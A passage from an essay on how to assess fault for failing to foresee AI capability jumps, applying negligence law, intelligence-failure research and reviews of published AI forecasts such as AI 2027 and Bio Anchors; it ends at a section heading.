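In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the lines holding it. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided that the barge's owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking and none from the collision. The court expected the attendant to be on board during working hours so that somebody would notice when something went wrong, but it did not expect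 him to predict or prevent the accident.

Learned Hand, who also wrote this decision, expressed the general rule as a formula. Let P be the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of taking adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if they fail to take the precautions when

B < P × L

Suppose a government agency faces a 2% chance of a jump in AI capability that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A precaution that costs 5 units would prevent the whole loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the agency should take the precaution. If a jump counts as foreseeable only when its probability is at least 20%, this one was not foreseeable, and a forecaster who gave it 2% did nothing wrong. The agency would still have no excuse if the jump happened and it had done nothing.

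The precaution is worth buying at any probability above 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. This threshold helps a reviewer decide which forecasting errors matter. If the evidence supported 2% and an adviser said 1%, the adviser was wrong by a factor of two, but the agency should have acted on either number. An adviser who said 0.3% would have led a sensible agency to do nothing. That error deserves much more scrutiny, although 0.3% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point.

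Many precautions prevent only part of a loss. If this one would prevent a fifth of it, its expected benefit is 4, and the agency has no duty to spend 5.

The same reasoning can create a duty to investigate before there is any duty to prepare. Say the agency thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger is only 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2.1%. Its overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.1% = 0.3%

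which is too low to justify the precaution. But a study costing 1 would reveal which figure is right. One time in ten, it would show a danger of 2.1%, and the agency would then spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 21, a gain of 16. The study is worth 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 on average, so the agency should pay for it. If the agency never commissions the study and the jump comes, it can't defend itself by saying that its estimate was only 0.3%.

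English-speaking courts outside America have reached similar conclusions without using a formula. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), the second *Wagon Mound* case, a ship had discharged oil that later caught fire on the water. A fire was very unlikely, but according to the summary *The Wagon Mound No.2*, the harm would be serious and preventing it would have cost nothing. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect such a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. He also distinguished real risks from mere possibilities that would never influence a reasonable person.

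That distinction is important for AI because anyone can make P × L large by imagining a big enough disaster, so some evidence has to support the probability. Even then, the formula gives a precise answer only when its inputs are precise, and people who argue about AI often disagree about P and L by factors of ten or more. They can still agree on precautions whose burden is below everyone's estimate of P × L.

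Applying the Hand formula also requires a full list of costs. A company that trains a model would pay for the precautions, but other people might suffer most of the loss, so the company has to count their losses as well as its own. Precautions against unlikely events also usually look wasteful. An agency that prepares for dangers that each have a 2% chance of occurring will see nothing happen in about 49 cases out of 50, and may lose its budget or its audience before one occurs.

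### Judging a surprised government

Courts usually judge one person or company, but an AI policy may depend on dozens of analysts, managers and ministers. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) offers the fullest method for dividing responsibility among such people. It draws on more than 170 interviews and six cases, including the Rwandan genocide and the rise of Islamic State.

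They establish how surprised officials were before considering fault. They define surprise as recognizing that events contradict one's earlier beliefs. A government can fail to act without being surprised, because it may see a crisis coming and decide that it can do nothing. Memories of surprise are unreliable. Analysts may play down how surprised they were because surprise suggests incompetence, and politicians may exaggerate it to explain why they did nothing.

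Ikani and colleagues measure surprise in three ways:

| | Partial surprise | Significant surprise | Perfect surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between event and beliefs | Officials thought it possible but unlikely | They thought it very unlikely or impossible | They never considered it |
| What surprised them | Some important features | All the main details, though they had general warning | The general threat as well as the details |
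| Who was surprised | Some analysts and decision-makers | Most of them | The whole government |

Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold would belong in the middle column of the first row. That placement doesn't imply that they were at fault.

For judging fault, the framework has six criteria. Three apply mainly to the people who produce forecasts and warnings:

- Accuracy is whether they were right about the things that mattered. It is only a starting point, because two errors can cancel out and produce a correct answer. Ikani and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis between errors that occur despite sound analysis and errors that better analysis would have avoided.
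- Timeliness is whether the warning left enough time to act. Analysts can often become more accurate by waiting, but a government may need months to send peacekeepers or election monitors.
- Convincingness is whether decision-makers could understand the warning and had good reason to believe it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials took a "fair chance" of success to mean that it was likely, when the odds were about one in three. Analysts should not try to persuade by claiming more confidence than they have.

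The other three apply mainly to decision-makers. They should give important warnings due attention, though they can't read everything and may reasonably deal with an immediate crisis first. They should be open to claims that contradict their views, as the EU's former foreign policy chief Javier Solana was when he sought out dissenting officials. And they should accept well-supported analysis of what is likely to happen, although they remain free to decide how to respond. They can reject a source for a known bias, but not because reading the evidence is too much work or accepting it would mean admitting an earlier mistake.

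Three factors can then raise or lower what a reviewer expects. The first is how hard the case was to diagnose, which depends on how sharply events broke with the past, how fast they moved and how well anyone hid them. The second is the organisation's capacity, such as whether it had the right experts and sources. The third is the political environment, including changes of government and competing crises.

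A lack of capacity doesn't always excuse a failure to foresee. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many European governments criticised how far their numbers of Russian speakers and Russia experts had fallen since the Cold War. Analysts can't be blamed for lacking colleagues their ministry never hired, but the ministry can be blamed if it had good reason to maintain that expertise. Its earlier decision not to do so is then an institutional benighting act, meaning a choice that left it less able to foresee what came later.

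### Tunisia and Crimea

Ikani and Meyer (2022), in *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, investigated why the Arab uprisings of 2010–11 and the crisis in Ukraine in 2013–14 surprised the EU. They used documents and 55 interviews to test five possible causes. Their evidence is relevant to most of the six criteria, though they did not go through them in turn.

Three years before the Arab uprisings, the EU's intelligence analysts wrote a remarkably accurate paper on the possibility of a wave of unrest across the Middle East. Few people received it. Its title used the phrase "worst case scenarios", which suggested a low probability, and EU institutions had no established procedure for responding to early warnings. In late 2010, EU staff in Tunis sent increasingly worried messages that President Ben Ali's regime would not last. One interviewee said the delegation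 often reported that things couldn't go on like this, but Brussels was not listening.

These warnings do fairly well on accuracy and timeliness, but the paper does badly on convincingness. The EU's leadership does badly on attention and openness. However, Ikani and colleagues consider the chain of events that followed one Tunisian's self-immolation in December 2010 impossible to forecast, even though experts had known for years that Tunisia and Egypt were at risk of upheaval. It would be fair to excuse officials for missing the date and speed of the uprisings, but to criticise them for giving so little thought to what they would do if a regime fell.

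In late 2013, EU analysts judged that Ukraine's President Yanukovych might well abandon a planned agreement with the EU and that protests would follow. Both happened. Russia's annexation of Crimea was a much greater surprise. Russia sent soldiers without insignia and denied that they were Russian, which made it hard to tell what was happening. European governments were also still occupied with the eurozone crisis.

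But the EU had treated the agreement mostly as a matter of trade. When Russia put economic pressure on its neighbours in the summer and autumn of 2013, the EU's institutions did not jointly reassess Russian strategy. France and Germany had people who could analyse the geopolitical risk, but largely left the subject to the European Commission. Ministers also discounted warnings from their Swedish and Polish colleagues because of where the warnings came from. Bias in a source can be a good reason for doubt, but the ministers seem to have treated it as a reason not to examine the argument.

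Ikani and Meyer found that political interference by member states and an organisational culture hostile to bad news played a large role in both cases, while a lack of secret intelligence played almost none. The United States and Britain collect far more secret intelligence than the EU but did no better.

This comparison is a good defense of the EU's analysts, since well-equipped peers made the same mistake. It is a weaker defense of their managers, because several officials described pressure to soften their reports. One said a superior had asked him to withdraw a report so that they could claim never to have received it. Ikani and Meyer could not verify these accounts.

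Both cases are also surprises, so they can't show how often other delegations said that things couldn't go on like this and nothing happened.

### Failures that good systems still produce

The political scientist Richard Betts thought reformers of intelligence agencies expected too much. In Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that some failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge in response, and reforms decay once the memory of a disaster fades. He put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

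The usual remedies have drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, leaders spend too much and stop responding to alarms. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the consensus, leaders may ignore the objections because making them is that person's job. Betts describes how a false alarm discredited the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar. In May 1973 Elazar thought an attack was likely, and none came. In October, when Egypt and Syria were about to attack, he had lost the credibility to challenge the intelligence officers who thought otherwise.

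Betts also repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He boasted that he had been wrong only twice. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts would have been useless to anyone who needed to prepare for a world war.

In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always available before a major failure, and yet failures are inevitable. If that is right, a correct warning in the files is very little evidence of fault, since a reviewer would find one after any major failure. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, likewise reports Betts's view that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons.

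Betts's argument is about many cases taken together and can't excuse any particular one. Some road accidents will always happen, but a driver who crashes while looking at a phone is still at fault. His argument does mean that a jump nobody predicted isn't proof that somebody failed. It also supports precautions that work without an accurate warning, such as a plan that an agency can use for several kinds of AI emergency.

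### What carries over to AI

The six criteria were designed for foreign policy, and they fit AI unevenly:

| Criterion | Whom it fits in AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Anyone who publishes a forecast | Well, since many outcomes have scores |
| Timeliness | Advisers and laboratories | Well, if the reviewer knows how long precautions take |
| Convincingness | Advisers | Partly, since contest entrants have nobody to convince |
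| Due attention | Governments and laboratory leaders | Well |
| Openness to unwelcome claims | Everyone | Well |
| Acceptance of the analysis | Governments and laboratory leaders | Poorly while experts disagree widely |

Acceptance is the most doubtful because it assumes there is an authoritative analysis to accept. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 allowed for several outcomes and offered ministers no single forecast that they could be blamed for rejecting, but they could still be at fault for planning as if only one of those outcomes were possible.

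A sharp break with the past is as good an excuse in AI as in foreign policy. Deception is a weaker excuse in AI because laboratories advertise their results, even though they keep some secrets for commercial reasons, and outsiders can test a released model in a way that nobody could test the Kremlin's intentions. Competing crises may excuse a government for a few weeks, but they are a poor excuse for a laboratory whose main business is AI.

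The framework also assumes that the surprise is a threat. A sudden gain in mathematical ability may do mostly good, so a reviewer has to count missed opportunities as well as harm. And the framework assumes that one group watches events while another causes them, but AI laboratories do both. Ikani and Meyer noticed a similar problem in governments, which struggle to foresee threats that their own policies help to create, because a warning would mean criticizing the policy. A laboratory's forecasters may face the same difficulty if they have to warn about a product their salaries depend on.

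### Four roles

Volunteers on a public forecasting site owe little more than to report what they believe and not claim research they haven't done. If they spend eight minutes on a question and get it badly wrong, the miss may be careless but not blameworthy, because nobody was entitled to more effort from them. The duty shifts to the people who use the forecasts. An organisation that presents them to a government as expert guidance should say how much time the volunteers spent and how wide the uncertainty is.

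Expert advisers have accepted a role that gives others a right to rely on them, so they should know the main published evidence, update their advice when it changes, and give probabilities where words like "unlikely" could mislead. They should also mention improbable outcomes with large consequences. An adviser who leaves such an outcome out of a briefing because its probability is only 2% has given bad advice, even if the estimate is correct.

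Regulators act on other people's forecasts, so they should record how they compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss. If a regulator employs nobody who can understand the technical evidence, a reviewer should find out why. The fault may lie with a legislature that refused to pay for such staff, or with managers who never asked for them.

Laboratories have the strongest duty to foresee jumps in capability, since they create the risk and see the evidence first. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) puts part of that duty in writing. Companies that sign it commit to estimating when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

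This wording requires a company to make an estimate and justify it, but not to get it right. A carefully reasoned estimate that turns out two years too late doesn't break the commitment, but producing no estimate does, even if no jump occurs. The commitment also weakens the objection about endless tracing, because a company that signed a promise to forecast can hardly claim it didn't know it was supposed to.

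Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under a rule like this, a company that forecasts too little acceleration may fail to apply its own policy in time, and it can't defend itself by saying that the acceleration had not yet happened.

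METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November 2026 that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. That finding doesn't by itself establish fault. If the signs in August were ambiguous and the company weighed them carefully, the error was excusable. If staff already had measurements that contradicted the report, the failure was mainly in analysis or disclosure, not foresight. To tell which happened, a reviewer would need to know what Anthropic had measured by August and who had seen the results. But from METR's published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't settle the question and have to rely on METR's judgement.

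## How post-mortems of AI forecasts have been carried out

Most reviews of AI forecasts compare predictions with results without judging whether the forecasters were at fault. The better ones also examine the causes of the errors. A review's usefulness depends on who chose the questions, whether the forecasts were on record, who graded them and what the graders used for comparison.

### A survey with written reasons

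The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, ran the survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. It wrote the questions in advance and recorded the answers, then reviewed them with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario called *AI 2027*. These were the main numerical results outside mathematics:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
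| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

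Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and called the forecast fairly close, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the gap between the forecast and the score. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test. The RE-Bench result, which makes the forecast look excellent, comes from one model's attempts at five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

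The AI Digest recruited survey respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the survey can't show what experts in general believed. But the revenue result is more striking because even this group expected only about half of what the companies earned.

To find causes, Epoch AI's reviewer read a few dozen respondents' written explanations. On Cybench, two mistakes seemed to be common. Some respondents said the benchmark was hard, but they didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. The first mistake looks avoidable, since anyone could have drawn the trend. The second was a sensible argument about incentives that turned out to be wrong.

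The reviewer also checked whether people had misread the revenue question, which asked for annualised revenue, not the year's total. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. The survey also gave the starting figure in annualised form, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have got an annualised answer. Misreading therefore explains little of the forecast error, although the few of the 317 respondents who explained their answers may not have been typical. This check is worth making before criticising a forecast.

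Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven numerical questions, including the one on mathematics, about 77% of 906 intervals contained the result, which is close to the ideal 80%. But coverage ranged from 87% on SWE-Bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, the 906 intervals amount to only seven tests.

### Grading *AI 2027*

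A scenario is harder to grade than a survey because it joins many predictions into one story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might advance from 2025 through 2027 and attached dates to many numerical predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded the part about 2025. They scored each numerical prediction by the pace of actual progress, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

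Their overall figure of about 65% depends on several choices. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. On the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace they had intended to show, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error. Readers relied on the published graph, so the forecast should be graded against it. The intended curve is more useful for judging how well the authors reasoned.

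An outside blogger at Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction, how much AI would speed up AI research, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose they predicted that the speed-up would grow from 25% to 50%, and later decided that it had grown from 5% to 30%. It grew by the predicted 25 points, but measured from the original starting point of 25%, it rose only 5 points, or 20% of the predicted growth. The blogger then corrected the post. Misjudging the starting level is still an error, but a different one from overestimating how fast the speed-up would grow.

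Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their figure to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put it at 70% to 90%. The second regrading left out some of the scenario's old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but it rose only to 74.5%. Leaving out such a poor prediction raises the average, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of questions.

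The same update lists public concern about AI as the scenario's biggest numerical error, but its authors wonder whether they picked a poor survey to measure it. They may be right, but a reviewer should still report the grade on the original measure first, because a forecaster can nearly always find a better measure after a miss.

Even a perfectly measured pace of 65% would not show that the authors had been too bullish, because they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. They have explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could fully automate coding was 2030, about five years after publication, while the scenario got there in about two. If progress were steady, that median would correspond to roughly 40% of the scenario's pace, so 65% was faster than Lifland had forecast.

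The findings of a review also depend on when it is done. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A reviewer of *AI 2027* would therefore have found its forecasters moving away from its timeline in January 2026 but back toward it by November.

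### An essay from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. An outsider graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The grader first had to decide what counted as a prediction, since the essay contained sentences such as "The hype is building." The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few searches.

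A commenter noticed that the totals in the results didn't add up. The yearly figures sum to 19 correct predictions, nine that were partly correct or unclear, and seven that were wrong. The share of correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when a story predicts further into the future.

The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been, from 1 for something people generally knew to 5 for something with no trend behind it. This improves on a simple count of hits, which gives no credit for boldness. But the grader knew the outcomes, and hindsight can make a correct prediction look easier than it was. Every prediction that was plainly wrong received at least a 3. Bold predictions may fail more often, or failed predictions may look bolder afterwards. To find out, someone who didn't know the results would have to rate the difficulty.

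Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had foreseen that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering. He thinks he predicted this by asking what the obvious next step was for each technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He had expected new chip factories to come sooner and AI propaganda to be far more common.

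In the interview, Kokotajlo comes closest to judging whether an error was avoidable when he discusses video games. He had expected AI assistants to play games with their users. He now thinks he should have roughly calculated the business case, because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue. Someone could have tried that calculation in 2021, though perhaps not with good cost figures. He is unsure whether his prediction about propaganda failed at all, and if it did, whether the cause was a change in companies' politics or technology that was harder to use than he thought. Without knowing this, nobody can say whether he should have predicted differently.

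### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd graded forecasts by several groups, so readers can compare how well the groups did on the same question. Most of Todd's numerical forecasts were answers to the LEAP panel, whose organisers chose the questions and recorded the answers beforehand.

Outside mathematics, the clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level by April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked plausible in October.

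The forecasts of economic effects were less uniform. Most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

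AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well to take what the leaders expected within six months and allow six to 18 months for it. That rule was easier to find in October 2026 than it would have been in early 2025, when it would have been one of many possible ways to discount the leaders' forecasts.

Todd attributes the errors to two habits: forecasting a midpoint between the older and newer trends, and underestimating how much very low scores would improve. The first was defensible while evidence was limited, but Todd could have corrected the second without new evidence. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

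### The dispute over Bio Anchors

In the most detailed argument about a single forecast, the critics disagree about whether one number was wrong or the whole method. Ajeya Cotra published the Bio Anchors model in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. It estimated when someone could train an AI roughly as capable as a human:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take. Cotra used several biological "anchors", such as the amount of computation in a human brain, and averaged over them.
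2. Estimate the growth of effective computing power, meaning the computing power available for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
3. Work out when the second quantity reaches the first.

The Bio Anchors model's central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was in the 2050s. By 2026, most forecasts were between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so the critics are judging the model against newer forecasts, not an outcome.

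Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold. Algorithms had improved about threefold a year, not 1.3-fold as Cotra had expected. That explains roughly three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth in computing power itself explains the rest.

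A simplified calculation shows how much this one input matters. Suppose that human-level AI needs 10¹² times the effective computing power of 2020, and keep Cotra's figure for the growth of computing power itself:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective computing power | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 1.7-fold, as the main study of 2020 found | 4.7-fold | 18 |
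| Threefold, as later data suggested | 8.3-fold | 13 |

If Cotra had not assumed slower progress for general ability, the estimate in this example would have been four years earlier (second row, with a halving time of 16 months). That would have removed less than half of the nine-year error. Research showing that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks came later, so most of the error in the central estimate was excusable on the evidence available in 2020.

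The model's certainty is harder to excuse. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Cotra knew she had spent little time on algorithmic progress, yet she used a single value for it in the model. That value could change the answer a lot, so she should have spent the extra hours on it first.

Some critics had said so beforehand. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two inputs and mentioned the weak basis for this input, but mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected and that the model should use ranges instead of fixed values. He had two more years of data, so his estimate doesn't show what Cotra could have known, but his point about ranges didn't depend on new data.

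Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach. The 2022 article excerpted in *Bio Anchors* reports his view that AI would come earlier than the model predicted, because researchers would find new paradigms that no trend could capture. Alexander thinks the main trends have continued without such a break. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models reason for longer before they answer, which drove much of the progress since 2024, is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter there disagrees, arguing that the method soon becomes too expensive to replace larger training runs.

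*Contra* also argues that averaging can't fix estimates of things nobody understands. If a calculation has five inputs, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. If one input has nothing to do with the question, the error could be any size. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of which took place in tiny worms. Alexander answers that removing the strange anchors barely changes the result, which is a good defence of the estimate but doesn't explain why they were included.

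*Contra* ends by saying that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, and that perhaps nothing more needs saying. Being right about the direction is evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, but a review also needs to examine whether things happened for the reasons he gave, so that readers can decide which method to trust.

Another explanation, suggested by a commenter at Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure may have set the acceptable answer in advance. If so, a better figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to adjust something else. Alexander had considered this but came to doubt it, because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter replies that Cotra later shortened her timelines through about five other changes, so there were other things she could have adjusted. Neither can prove their case from the published report. Dated drafts would show whether inputs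 changed after Cotra had seen the results. When Kokotajlo's group chose inputs for its own model in 2026, it tried not to look at the results first, and admitted one exception.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come early and six late. AI had learned to write simple Python programs five years earlier than forecast, but it still could not fold laundry as well as the best humans, though the experts had expected it to do so by about 2021.

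Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones came early and none late. The contrast is partly due to timing, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024 and Alexander graded it in 2023, when nothing could have been late yet. Three of the nine milestones had happened before the survey began, and ChatGPT accounted for five of the other six, so the nine early results are much closer to one surprise than to nine.

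Researchers who answered an unpaid survey expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, so it was a real surprise when AI reached them in about three months. It is more embarrassing that their median date for AI playing poker at championship level was 2027, when a program had already done it in 2019. The respondents could have found this out, but they hadn't agreed to research their answers.

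Alexander suspects that many experts answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years. It would have slipped by six if the experts had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The balanced result in 2016 may therefore be partly luck.

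Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton later explained that he had been thinking only of reading scans, which is one part of the job. A reviewer would have to grade the claim about scans separately from the advice about training. The forecast is also famous because it failed so visibly, so it is weak evidence of how often experts expect too much.

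On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and undertook to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such predictions are a good way to test hype, but they can fail only if progress is faster than Brooks expected. They count as correct even if the event happens decades after the year he named. His record therefore can't be compared directly with that of someone who predicts when things will happen.

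### Does everyone underestimate AI?

The claim holds up for some kinds of outcome and some years, but the evidence for it from before ChatGPT is weak. Besides the 2016 survey, whose results were balanced, Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

Since then, forecasters have clearly underestimated company revenue and many benchmark results, especially when they looked more than a year ahead. They have not consistently underestimated public concern, chip factories, propaganda or the wider economy. A post-mortem that covers only benchmarks and revenue will therefore make nearly everyone look too cautious. As in the 2022 tournament, the underestimates also share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than expected.

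Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a fairer test, because they include tasks that she expected AI to fail. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being completed by the end of the year and another five about a 20% chance, so AI should complete about five of the ten. According to a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), by mid-August AI had clearly completed two, probably completed a third, and met a fourth at least in spirit, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

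Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. How soon AI completed particular tasks supports this better than the number it completed, since four out of ten by August is compatible with five by December. She also admits that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI, so even this list was not a neutral sample.

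### What the reviews leave out

The table compares how the reviews were carried out. "Avoidable" refers to whether the reviewer asked if better reasoning or more effort would have prevented the error.

| Forecast | Who chose the questions | Who graded | Compared with | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | AI Digest | AI Digest and Epoch AI | Other respondents | Partly |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Two of its authors | The scenario's pace | Rarely |
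| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The grader, from the text | One outsider | Isaac Asimov's record | No |
| Todd's forecasts | Mostly LEAP | Todd | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Partly |
| Bio Anchors | Critics, from the model | Alexander and others | Later data and earlier critics | Yes, without agreement |
| 2016 expert survey | Grace | Alexander, with other judges | The 2022 survey | No |
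| Cotra's 2026 tasks | Cotra | Cotra, with AI models | Her own probabilities | No |

All of these forecasts were on record before the outcome, which is a strength. But forecasters graded themselves in three of the seven cases. They know best what they meant, and several were hard on themselves, but they also decide which ambiguous cases count. Outside graders aren't always fully independent either. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and the outsider who graded Kokotajlo's essay changed some scores after hearing from Lifland.

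Some reviewers now use AI for part of the work. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to grade Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. A model has no reputation to protect, but it can still make errors. In the test on Kokotajlo's essay, grades from an older model without web search differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. When Cotra asked two models whether AI had organised a child's birthday party, one answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it had not.

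Few reviews compare forecasts with a simple rule, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its 2022 tournament. None of the seven reviews includes a dated list of the evidence available to forecasters. This makes their explanations hard to verify, because checking whether someone ignored a trend requires knowing which data points were public on the day of the forecast. The reviews also seldom separate a bad forecast from a blameworthy one. Steinhardt's review of the MATH forecasts went further than most by examining the forecasters' pay, the software and what other forecasters had expected.

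A sound review would record:

- the exact question, who chose it and when, along with any questions they considered and dropped
- each forecast as a spread of probabilities, with its date and the reasons for it
- every relevant piece of evidence up to the cutoff, with its date and who had access to it
- a grade from someone with no stake in the result, with the forecaster's objections kept separate
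- the score of a simple trend line and of other forecasters, by a method fixed before the outcome
- an estimate of what probability the evidence supported, ideally from people who don't know what happened
- a separate verdict on whether the forecaster made the effort that their role required.

Much of this record exists for Cybench. The question and forecasts have dates, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and some respondents explained their thinking. The respondents were volunteers, so there is little reason to blame them. To decide whether the miss was avoidable, someone would still have to list the scores that were public when each person answered, extend the trend, and see whether it went above 62%.

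## Applying the standards to AI's advance in mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Few capability jumps are as well documented as AI's advance in mathematics. Several groups forecast it at different dates, and many forecasters wrote down their reasons before they knew the results. The advance needs more than one verdict because people were forecasting different things: a benchmark score (a level), whether AI could prove important theorems that nobody had proved (a kind of ability), and when it would solve one of the most famous open problems (a date).

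### What AI achieved

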